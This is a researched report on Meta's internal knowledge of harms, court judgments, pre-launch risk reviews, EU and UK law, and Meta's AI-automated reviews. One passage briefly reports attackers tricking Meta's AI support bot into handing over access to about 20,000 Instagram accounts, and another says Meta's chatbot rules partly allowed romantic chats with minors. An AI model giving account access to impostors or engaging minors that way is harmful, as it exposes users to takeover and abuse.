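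Another researcher set up a dummy account in 2019 and followed Facebook's recommendations. Within days, CBS News reported, Facebook was showing the account only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content. The researcher called the study "Carol's Journey to QAnon", after an American conspiracy movement. The test showed that the recommendations could lead a user to such content, but not how many real users they led there.

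Facebook told CBS News that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the company existed. Experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election give this reply some support. Volunteers who were given a chronological feed for three months showed no measurable change in political attitudes. They saw less uncivil content, but more from untrustworthy sources. The experiment could not test how years of ranking had affected politicians and publishers, who still had to write for the ranked feeds everyone else saw.

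### What Facebook did about the ranking

In September 2020, about three years after the employee's warning, Facebook reduced the value of an angry reaction to zero. According to The Washington Post, people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not fall.

Other repairs did involve a tradeoff with engagement, the amount of activity on the site. Facebook's ranking also gave extra credit to posts it expected people to share in long chains. Researchers found that this favoured false and divisive material, and Facebook removed the credit for posts about politics and health. In April 2020 the integrity team proposed applying this and other changes more widely. A researcher later told colleagues in a memo that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to go ahead with parts of the plan "if there was material tradeoff" with engagement.

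This is the clearest case in the Haugen documents of a company that knew about a harm and accepted it. Researchers had identified the harm, a fix existed, and Zuckerberg considered how much engagement it would lose. But the memo is second-hand, and he apparently objected only to fixes that would reduce engagement by more than a little. Facebook also maintained that engagement with friends and family was good for people, which would make a loss of engagement partly a loss to users.

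Some of the people who proposed fixes thought the pattern was general. In August 2020 a researcher on the integrity team complained in a resignation letter, which CBS News reviewed, that decision makers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" promising measures on several occasions. Boland said Facebook's people "clean up the mess after the fact".

### How much hate speech Facebook removed

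In early 2021 Facebook publicly reported a proactive rate of about 97% for hate speech, counting only the posts it acted on. In Haugen's documents, according to The Wall Street Journal, a senior engineer estimated in 2019 that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for just 2% of the views of hate speech on the site. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

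A Facebook researcher estimated that the company caught less than 1% of the hate speech posted in Afghanistan, according to CBS News. Facebook lacked the tools to moderate many languages well, a weakness it had already discovered in Myanmar.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied that removals were the wrong measure. Facebook also ranked suspect posts lower so that fewer people saw them, and the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half over three quarters, to about 0.05% of views. Rosen was right that a post nobody sees does little harm, but the rate in Afghanistan could be much higher than the worldwide average. Facebook's staff had estimates that would have corrected the impression left by the 97% figure, and the company did not publish them.

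### Emergency measures in the 2020 election

Before the November 2020 U.S. presidential election, Facebook prepared dozens of temporary measures, which its staff called "break the glass" after the sign on a fire alarm. The company stopped recommending political groups and made it harder for new groups to grow quickly. It also lowered the threshold at which its software reduced the spread of posts that might break the rules.

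A company might want such measures to be temporary because using the lower score demotes more innocent posts. If a classifier's scores are accurate, one in ten posts with a score of 90% is innocent, compared with half of those with a score of 50%. Facebook could reasonably accept more unfair demotions during a disputed election than in an ordinary month.

After the election, Facebook relaxed many of the measures. Supporters of the defeated president, Donald Trump, organised in "Stop the Steal" groups, which falsely claimed that the election had been stolen. Facebook removed the largest group in early November, after it gained more than 300,000 members in about a day, but others kept growing. On 6 January 2021, as a crowd attacked the Capitol, Facebook restored some of the measures.

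In an internal review afterwards, researchers called Facebook's enforcement "piecemeal" and wrote that the company had little policy for harm that real people coordinate under their own names, CBS News reported. Facebook had built its rules on coordinated behaviour after 2016 to catch fake accounts run by foreign governments. The groups of 2020 consisted largely of real Americans, so the company had prepared partly for the previous election's problem.

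Facebook replied that it had adjusted the measures as the signs of danger changed, had kept some of them through February, and did not cause the attack. The documents cannot show what difference the measures would have made if they had been in force in January. Facebook had foreseen disorder well enough to build the tools in advance, so its mistake, if it made one, was judging that the danger had passed.

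### What Instagram's researchers learned from teenagers

Haugen's documents on Instagram drew the most public anger, but they rest on weaker research. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems surveyed, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some other findings came from interviews with only 40 teenagers.

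These objections to the headlines are fair. The girls were also reporting what they believed Instagram did to them, not a measured effect. The research is still evidence about the company, because its managers had to decide whether to act on the evidence they had. Instagram also ran an experiment on one feature.

### Project Daisy

Teenagers told Instagram's researchers that the number of likes shown on posts made them anxious, and in 2019 the company began testing a version that hid the number from everyone except the post's author. Staff called the test Project Daisy, after the petal-plucking game "he loves me, he loves me not". They hoped it would make posting less stressful and show that the company cared about users' well-being.

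The company compared users who had the new version with users who did not. It ran a smaller test on Facebook, only in Australia. Changes in advertising were as follows, with margins of error:

| Measure | Instagram | Facebook, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% ± 0.9 | −0.23% ± 2.29 |
| Advertisements shown in the feed | −0.06% ± 0.19 | −0.29% ± 0.27 |
| Clicks on advertisements | −0.92% ± 0.30 | −0.43% ± 0.31 |
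| Clicks per advertisement shown in the feed | −0.61% ± 0.32 | −0.20% ± 0.27 |

Where the margin of error is larger than the change, the test found no clear effect. Instagram's revenue loss was only just larger than its margin, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. Bloomberg reported that Instagram had about $20 billion in advertising revenue in 2019, so a 1% loss would be about $200 million a year. The loss formula in the first section treats the loss from a review as a few days' delay, but Project Daisy would have reduced revenue every year that like counts stayed hidden.

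The benefit was harder to express in money. Users cared less about likes, and many in the test thought the change was good for them and others. One was pleased that nobody else would notice when a post "flopped". But according to The Wall Street Journal, staff told Zuckerberg in a 2020 slide that overall measures of well-being had not changed. Some users also missed the counts, which had helped them find popular posts. Teenagers responded much the same way on Facebook as on Instagram, while older Facebook users had never worried much about likes.

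The researchers tentatively recommended launching on Instagram and dropping the project on Facebook, where teenagers were only about 5% of users. They admitted that their findings did not strongly support a launch and described the decision as "a judgment call". They cited the enthusiasm of politicians, journalists and academics as a reason to go ahead. They planned to launch on 3 March 2020, with a publicity strategy to ensure that the parent company got the credit.

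Instagram did not launch it. A later internal document set out two options: launch after more research and adjustments, or block the launch because the project had missed its commercial targets. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting users had to switch on. It explained that some people had found hidden counts helpful and others annoying.

This defence has some force, because a choice suits people who disagree, but most people never change a default setting, and the teenagers most anxious about likes may be the least willing to hide theirs when their friends do not. Project Daisy would have worked best if it had hidden likes for everyone at once. Facebook's staff had identified a likely harm, built an alternative and tested it before release, which is nearly everything that advocates of prevention ask for. Their managers then weighed a modest benefit against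 a modest loss and chose the version that put less revenue at risk.

Zuckerberg rejected a proposal to ban Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, although several senior executives and outside advisers supported it. According to a lawsuit by Massachusetts, he wrote in 2020 that there was demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. He wanted evidence of injury before acting, whereas the executives were willing to act on expert opinion.

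### Zhang, Béjar and the virtual reality researchers

Three other disclosures concern harms that staff had reported to their superiors.

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, worked on fake engagement at Facebook until the company dismissed her in September 2020. In a farewell memo, which BuzzFeed News published in part, Zhang wrote that governments and parties in several countries were using fake accounts to mislead their own citizens. In Honduras, staff of the president's Facebook page had created hundreds of pages that posed as ordinary people and praised him. Zhang reported the pages in 2018, and Facebook took nearly a year to remove them. Facebook replied that it had removed more than 100 such networks around the world, and it disagreed with Zhang's account of its priorities. Those removals do not explain the delay in Honduras, where Facebook had evidence once Zhang reported the pages.

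Arturo Béjar led a Facebook user safety team from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In November 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that two years earlier he had emailed Zuckerberg and other executives the results of a large survey of Instagram users. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 13% reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Béjar said the company did not act adequately on the results. Meta answered that surveys of users' perceptions are only one part of its safety work, and that these surveys had led to features such as warnings before a hurtful comment.

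Meta's published prevalence of bullying on Instagram in 2021 was about 0.05% of views, which seems to contradict a survey in which bad experiences were common. The two kinds of figure can agree. If a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week and each has an independent 0.05% chance of containing bullying, the chance of seeing at least one such post is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Content that makes up a tiny share of views can therefore reach a large share of people. Many sexual advances also arrive in private messages, which a measure based on views of posts is not designed to count. The survey has a weakness too, because users may describe something as an unwanted advance when Meta's rules allow it. But a teenager's description is arguably a better guide to harm than those rules.

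In September 2025 a group of current and former employees disclosed thousands of pages about Meta's virtual reality products. They claimed that after Haugen's leak, the company's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety. One slide from November 2021 advised researchers that they could reduce risk by working under attorney-client privilege or by stating their findings less definitively. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under 10, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording. Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false story, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022.

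The number of studies does not address the complaint that lawyers removed material from them. If the employees are right, the lack of later documents as frank as Haugen's is not evidence that Meta's products became safer. A company that records its doubts creates evidence its opponents can use, which it could avoid by never investigating.

### New Mexico's child-safety case

A trial gives outsiders a better look at internal documents than a leak does, because lawyers can demand documents that no whistleblower thought to copy, and the company can call its own witnesses to respond to the documents. In 2026, New Mexico won two cases against Meta in state court. The first, on child safety, began with a jury trial that ran from February to March.

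According to the Associated Press' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026), the state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about the dangers of child sexual exploitation. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026) reported that Meta disagreed with the verdict and planned to appeal.

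Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. On 6 August he ruled for the state. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) contains the following internal evidence about what Meta knew:

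- By 2018, staff had described automatic video play, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like".
- In June 2019, an internal study of Instagram found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, belonged to teenagers.
- In October 2020, an employee wrote in a chat that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the improper connections between adults and minors.
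- In August 2022, a presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

The study of groomers is the most serious item. Instagram's recommendation software was working as designed when it learned what interested a user and supplied more of it. Béjar testified that the product was "very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in little girls. The 80% figure comes from one employee's chat message, and the judge did not explain how the employee calculated it.

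Instagram made new accounts of users under 16 private by default in July 2021, two years after the study, and extended the protection to existing teenagers' accounts from September 2024, five years after it. Lawyers for school districts and others suing Meta in federal court claimed in a filing made public in 2025 that the company had considered making teenagers' accounts private by default earlier, and that by 2020 its growth team had predicted Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Meta said the filing relied on cherry-picked quotations. The New Mexico judge acknowledged that Meta had greatly improved its protections for teenagers while the case was under way.

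#### Did Meta's products cause the harm?

The two sides disagreed sharply about whether social media had caused illness, which is a separate question from whether its risks were known. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. His estimate relies on comparing pupils who use social media more with those who use it less. For example, high school students who used it more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression. Ward adjusted for the other causes that the survey had recorded, but his estimate is too high if unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more, or if an unrecorded cause affects both.

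Meta's experts testified that the research did not definitively prove that social media causes mental illness. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. A civil court may do this because it has to decide what is more likely than not. The ruling does not settle the scientific question, and Ward's estimate covers all social media, not only Meta's. This objection about causation applies much less to the evidence on exploitation, because it is clear without a survey how recommending a child's account to a predator endangers the child.

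#### What the judge ordered

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention over five years. For New Mexico users under 18, he ordered it to stop most notifications at night and during school hours and to limit use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month. Meta may not recommend their accounts to adults they aren't connected to. It must also hide like counts by default, and a teenager can restore them only with a parent's permission. The like-count rule resembles the version of Project Daisy that Instagram decided not to launch.

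The judge ordered changes to defaults. He found that endless scrolling, autoplay and the ranking of posts encouraged compulsive use, but refused to restrict them because rules about how a site presents other people's posts could conflict with free speech law and Section 230, and would bind only one of several competitors.

The judge also found that Meta's public reports did not adequately warn users. An expert for the state testified that the reports measured Meta's compliance with its own ability to detect problems. That describes the proactive rate well but does not describe prevalence fairly. The judge's other objection was that few users would ever find the reports, which had no direct link from Meta's home page.

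The judge also addressed whether Meta should have foreseen misuse of its chatbots. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as intended. The judge held that harmful use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He could reach this conclusion without an internal study because Meta had long experience with teenagers on its other products. He ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexual chats with minors, which its own leaked chatbot rules had partly allowed.

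### The $25 billion judgment

New Mexico's second case began with Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz and used it to target advertisements in the 2016 election. In September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Facebook had misled the public, but the first reports did not make clear what it had misled them about. ABC News' *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026) mentioned only privacy and Facebook's promised investigations of data brokers.

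The jury also faulted Facebook's statements about harmful content. According to the fullest account, Hendricks's *Potential $219 billion penalty* (2026), jurors considered statements by Zuckerberg and other executives in five categories and found wilful violations in all of them: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the site's rules, and the investigation after Cambridge Analytica. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* also lists hate speech and misinformation.

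In one of Haugen's documents, from December 2020, a Facebook researcher wrote that the company "routinely makes exceptions for powerful actors" when enforcing its rules. The researcher also wrote that senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg, made the final decision on some prominent posts.

The jury reached a total of 43,899,720 violations by counting New Mexico's whole population, about 2.1 million people, for each of many statements, whether or not they used Facebook. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion. In October Judge Francis Mathew set it at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Mathew wrote that the wrongdoing went "to the heart of Facebook's core business practices", according to MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026). He also found that Zuckerberg knew users did not understand their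 privacy settings and exploited their confusion, as *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026) reported at second hand.

The size of the penalty is a poor measure of the harm. Meta's lawyer pointed out that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or suffered from them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta had argued for at most $3.4 billion, while the state wanted $35 billion to $40 billion. The verdict concerns what executives told the public about their safety work, not whether that work was adequate. A company could avoid this kind of liability by improving its products or just by making fewer promises about them.

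Meta expects to win on appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, Reuters, 2026) reports that legal experts gave the company a strong chance of at least a reduction. But the debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). That comes to $3.75 billion in the first year. The state's attorney general expected an appeal to take two to three years.

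## Risk review before launch on platforms, 2012 to 2026

Facebook's managers chose to test Project Daisy before release. A pre-launch risk review makes that kind of assessment a formal step that a product change must pass before release. The review usually results in a list of changes to the product, and occasionally in a decision not to launch it.

### Reviewing direct messages for teenagers

TSPA describes a review in which staff from across the company comment on how a design could cause harm and then agree on a plan to reduce it. Companies organise the details differently. If a video app popular with teenagers wanted to add direct messages, the review might go like this:

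1. The product manager fills in a form on what the feature does, who can use it, where it will open and what data it collects.
2. A reviewer decides how much scrutiny the feature needs. TSPA counts both private messaging and access by children as risk factors, so this feature gets a full review.
3. Staff from product, engineering, research, trust and safety, legal and public policy comment. A researcher might report how adults approach teenagers on rival apps, for example.
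4. Testers try to misuse an early version, a practice known as red teaming. One might pose as an adult stranger and try to reach a teenager's test account.
5. The reviewers score each risk by its severity and its likelihood.
6. The reviewers and the product team agree on safeguards and score the risks again.
7. Someone approves the launch, approves it on conditions or rejects it.
8. The product team confirms that it has met the conditions, launches the feature and watches for problems.

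The scores for this feature might look like this, with severity and likelihood each on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Invented example | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Safeguard | New likelihood | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult grooms a teenager | 5 | 3 | 15 | Adults cannot message teenagers they are not connected to | 1 | 5 |
| A teenager sees an unwanted nude photograph | 4 | 4 | 16 | The app blurs the photograph and offers a block button | 2 | 8 |
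| Classmates bully a teenager | 3 | 5 | 15 | Every chat has a report button | 4 | 12 |
| A teenager receives spam | 1 | 5 | 5 | New accounts can send only a few messages a day | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying likelihood by severity makes risks easy to compare, but the result can mislead. Grooming starts with the same score as bullying, and after the safeguard it scores 5, the same as spam with no safeguard. Even a low likelihood can mean many victims. If two million teenagers use the messages and an adult grooms one in 10,000 of them each year, 200 will be groomed each year. TSPA suggests also considering scale and frequency, and a company could require senior staff to decide on any risk with a severity of 5, whatever its score.

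A 40-year-old can get around the first safeguard by registering as a 15-year-old, so the reviewers might delay the launch until the app can check ages. Bullying remains likely despite the safeguards because most bullies are people the teenager already knows.

Companies differ on who can block a launch. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, that Meta's risk assessors previously had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Where reviewers can only advise, the decision may fall to an executive whose main job is to grow the product.

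### From privacy settlements to safety by design

Meta's reviews grew out of a privacy dispute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing or publishing it. The agency also alleged that a redesign of the site exposed information users might have chosen to hide, without warning them. Facebook denied wrongdoing but settled. The resulting 2012 order required a privacy programme covering the risks of both future and existing products, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024).

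In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the FTC began to investigate whether Facebook had broken that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to accept stricter terms. Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), the company has to do the following:

- Before introducing any new or modified product, service or practice, it must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users receive enough notice.
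- It must record whether it approved the change, approved it on conditions or rejected it.
- If the change presents a material risk, it must write a fuller report. The order's examples of material risk include products aimed at minors. The report must list any known safeguards that the company decided not to use, with a reason for each.
- Every quarter, a compliance officer must send these reports to the chief executive and to an outside assessor.

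The assessor examines the whole programme every two years for 20 years and may not rely mainly on what management says. The list of rejected safeguards is especially useful because the FTC can request it as evidence about privacy. Outsiders obtained this kind of evidence about other harms only through whistleblowers and trials.

The order covers only risks to information, so a messaging feature could pass its privacy review and still expose teenagers to bullying. Meta examined such dangers in separate integrity reviews. Meta uses "integrity" to mean work against abuse, while in the order the word means protecting data from corruption or falsification.

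The first outside assessment, which covered October 2020 to April 2021, found that the main foundations of the privacy programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" was needed. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, issued in May 2023, quotes this conclusion, though most of the detail is redacted in the public version.

The FTC also described a failure in Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13 whose parents were supposed to approve every contact. From June 2018 to July 2019, children using Android devices could start group chats between contacts whose parents had not approved them to talk to each other, because the app did not check for that approval. A reviewer who read only a description of the app would have missed the fault, which was in the code rather than the design.

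The FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing anything new or modified until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. A law firm's commentary, *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The objection is reasonable, since a gap in one part of the programme could delay a harmless or even protective change in another. Meta disputed the findings and the FTC's authority to reopen the order. After a hearing in November 2024, and with Meta's court challenges still pending, the FTC decided that it had the authority.

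Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, helped extend the idea of protection by design from privacy to abuse. In 2019 it published three safety by design principles. Under these, companies rather than users bear the main responsibility for safety, users should have control over their own experience, and companies should be open about and accountable for their safety work. The principles were voluntary and included no criteria for which launches a company should stop.

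### What EU and UK law require

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. The companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, and pay for an independent audit each year. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

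The UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers small services as well as large ones. Under section 9(4), a service must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content risks before making "any significant change" to its design or operation. Services that children are likely to use have a similar duty for content harmful to children. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

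British law is more lenient with new services than with existing ones. Ofcom, the British regulator, says in its guidance *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* that a new service has three months after launch to complete its first risk assessment. A start-up can therefore launch a messaging app before assessing it, but a company that adds messaging to an existing app must assess the feature first.

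Neither law requires a regulator to approve a launch, and under both, the company first judges whether a change is "critical" or "significant". A company could hardly argue that direct messages for teenagers fall below that threshold. The significance of Facebook's 2017 decision to count an emoji reaction as five likes would have been easier to miss, because the change looked like a small adjustment to a formula.

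The EU has used its rule against a launch at least once. In spring 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that let adults watch videos and invite friends to earn points, which they could exchange for rewards such as gift vouchers. The European Commission opened a case because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks beforehand, particularly the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them permanently from the EU. The case ended without a ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law. People were already using the rewards when the Commission stepped in, but it did so within weeks, much faster than Meta dealt with Instagram's recommendations to groomers.

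### The quality of the assessments

The largest platforms had to complete their first EU risk assessments by August 2023 but did not have to publish them until 25 November 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over!*. With a delay of 15 months, a yearly report cannot help outsiders question a launch.

Nineteen services published assessments and audits in that first round, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability*. The institute found in *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* that most of the assessments gave too little attention to how a platform's design contributes to risk. They were also vague about the data and methods behind their conclusions. For instance, a company might report that it had given teenagers a block button without showing how many used it or whether they then received less abuse.

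Later rounds also disappointed civil society groups. *From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on elections and public debate in the reports published in November 2025. According to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three rounds and concluded that the assessments were unlikely to bring meaningful accountability in their current form. These groups campaign for stronger digital rights, but their complaints match those of the Georgetown researchers.

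In Britain, Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reviewed 104 assessments from the first year and found "notable issues". According to *New Year New Risk Assessment*, by the law firm Katten, almost all companies submitted their records on time, and many records were of high quality. But 69 of the 104 did not name a person responsible for the assessment, and few contained good evidence that the company's safeguards worked. Many also left out how the company would assess new features, the part that matters most before a launch.

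Companies also tended to rate their own risks as low. *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), a briefing by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, reports that no platform rated itself high-risk for showing children suicide and self-harm content, and that one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it considered. The charity's tests found that more than 95% of the posts recommended to a 15-year-old's account on Instagram and TikTok were harmful. Like Facebook's dummy-account test in 2019, these tests show what the platforms could recommend but don't measure what a typical teenager sees.

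Low risk ratings are convenient for the companies because a British service that finds more risk must adopt more safeguards. Ofcom challenged some of the ratings and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns. All 11 revised their assessments or sent more information, according to Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). Snapchat substantially improved its assessment of illegal content, so it must now take a wider range of measures.

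The Molly Rose Foundation wanted public penalties instead of private discussions. By December 2025 Ofcom had investigated 92 services and issued three fines under the act as a whole, according to MLex's *Tech platforms' online safety risk mitigation examined in UK watchdog's report* (2025). In April 2026 Ofcom demanded second-year assessments for 43 services by the end of July and expected the most widely used services to publish summaries later in the year.

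### Meta's automated reviews

In 2025, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, according to internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained. Until then, people had carried out almost all of them. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and the requirements that the product must meet, and the team verifies that it has met them before launching. People no longer review every project by default, but they still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk or those whose team asks for help.

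The result depends on what the team writes in the questionnaire. Suppose the video app lets two people exchange messages only if they follow each other, and the product manager answers "no" to a question about contact with strangers. The software may then fail to flag the risk that an adult persuades a teenager to follow back. A reviewer who had seen adults do this on another app would probably ask about it.

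Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to make privacy a priority. Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He saw room for some automation but expected the quality of reviews to suffer if Meta took it too far. The campaign group EPIC argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that a reviewer needs expertise from several fields and an understanding of who will use the product.

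Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She argued that a company needs more AI if it wants both speed and quality, because "humans can only do so much in a period of time", but she added that people must check the systems.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These subjects are sensitive, though a small change within them, such as a new colour for the button teenagers use to report content, may carry little risk. Meta's audits could improve the software over time, but if they take place after launch, they are a reactive check on a review meant to anticipate harm.

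The loss formula from the first section can help estimate when an instant review is worth having. Suppose a 14-day human review prevents 30% of the loss and costs $140,000 in delay, while an instant review prevents 10% and costs almost nothing.

| Invented case, in thousands of dollars | Loss without review | Net gain from human review | Net gain from instant review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible harm | 200 | 60 − 140 = −80 | 20 |
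| Permanent harm | 2,200 | 660 − 140 = 520 | 220 |

The instant review is better in the first case and much worse in the second. Meta's plan is therefore defensible if it reliably sends human reviewers the features that could do permanent damage. Under the new process, the product team often decides which features to send, and Krieger's objection about incentives applies directly to that decision.

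In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told staff that automation had reduced the need for those jobs.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) is Meta's fullest public account of the new system. Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. In most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it, which sounds like more human involvement than the 2025 documents described. The AI also scans proposals and code while engineers are still working on them, an advantage because a scan might catch a coding error like the one in Messenger Kids before any child used the app. Protti called the results "dramatically better" but gave no error rates or other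 figures to support this.

Meta's second 90% target is for the review of posts and advertisements, not new products. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June 2026 and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. Shortly before, attackers had tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. A tool that can give someone access to an account is a clear candidate for a full human review, since impostors have long tried the same trick on human support staff.

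### Do the reviews reduce harm?

Nobody appears to have published a study showing that pre-launch reviews reduce harm on platforms. TSPA explains that such a study would have to estimate what would have happened without the review, and that the field has no standard measures for this. It suggests tracking the process instead, using measures such as the share of launches that went through a risk assessment and the share of recommended safeguards that were ready at launch. These figures are easy to collect, but a company could score 100% on both even if its reviewers missed every serious risk.

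Simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed features would also give the wrong answer. Suppose a company reviews its 100 riskiest features, which would otherwise cause ten serious incidents each, and the reviews cut this to five. It launches 900 safer features without review, and they cause one incident each. The reviewed features have five times as many incidents per feature as the others, even though the reviews prevented 500 incidents.

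A company with thousands of launches a year could better test whether full reviews reduce harm by randomly assigning medium-risk features to a full or an instant review and counting the incidents that follow. Outsiders could also make a rough comparison at Meta, which automated reviews but left decisions about products and data in the EU under the control of its Irish headquarters. If harm rose elsewhere but not in the EU, that would be only weak evidence for the older reviews, because Meta loosened its content rules in the same year and European law differs in many other ways.

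The evidence is better for some individual safeguards. In a randomised test, Twitter asked some users to reconsider before posting a reply that its software judged offensive, and they posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users it did not ask. Project Daisy, by contrast, did not change overall measures of well-being. By inference, a review that recommends safeguards with good test results probably does some good.

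Early results from Britain are discouraging. In May 2026 Ofcom reported "little change" in children's overall exposure to harmful content since its child safety duties took effect in July 2025, according to Newswav's *UK watchdog slams TikTok, YouTube*. But the duties had been in force for less than a year, a short time for a law to work, and the finding covers everything children see, not only features that companies have reviewed and launched since July 2025.

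### Smaller teams and legal compliance

A useful review needs experienced people with time to think about a feature, and companies have been cutting their trust and safety teams since 2022. X told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that between Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 and May 2023, it cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide and its trust and safety engineers by 80%. Engineers build the safeguards that a review recommends, so a company without them may be able to identify a risk but not reduce it.

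Casey Newton's July 2025 Platformer article, *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, describes repeated layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies. Newton blames political pressure from American conservatives and Elon Musk's example, but also the Digital Services Act, which he thinks helped turn an idealistic effort to protect human rights into "a dull compliance regime". He fears that trust and safety will come to resemble human resources, a department that claims to serve people but mainly protects the company from lawsuits.

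The vague assessments in Europe and Britain support Newton's description of the work, but they do not show that the law caused the decline. X had made its deepest cuts before the EU's duties took effect in August 2023. Trust and safety workers told Newton that new laws had finally forced their companies to pay attention to child safety. A legal duty can protect a review from managers who would otherwise drop it to save time, as the EU's rules may have done for Meta's European users.

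A company can meet a duty to produce a risk assessment without anyone there having thought hard about the product. In 2025, according to the Molly Rose Foundation, Ofcom said it was relaxed about Meta using generative AI to produce its risk assessments, as long as they were "suitable and sufficient". Such software may well help an expert write a better assessment, but it could also let a company with few experts left send the regulator an acceptable document about a feature that none of them has examined.

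## The first generative models: staged access and open weights, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared what people would do with it. Nobody outside the organisation had used the model yet. AI researchers usually published their trained models for anyone to download. GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose.

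### GPT-2 in four sizes

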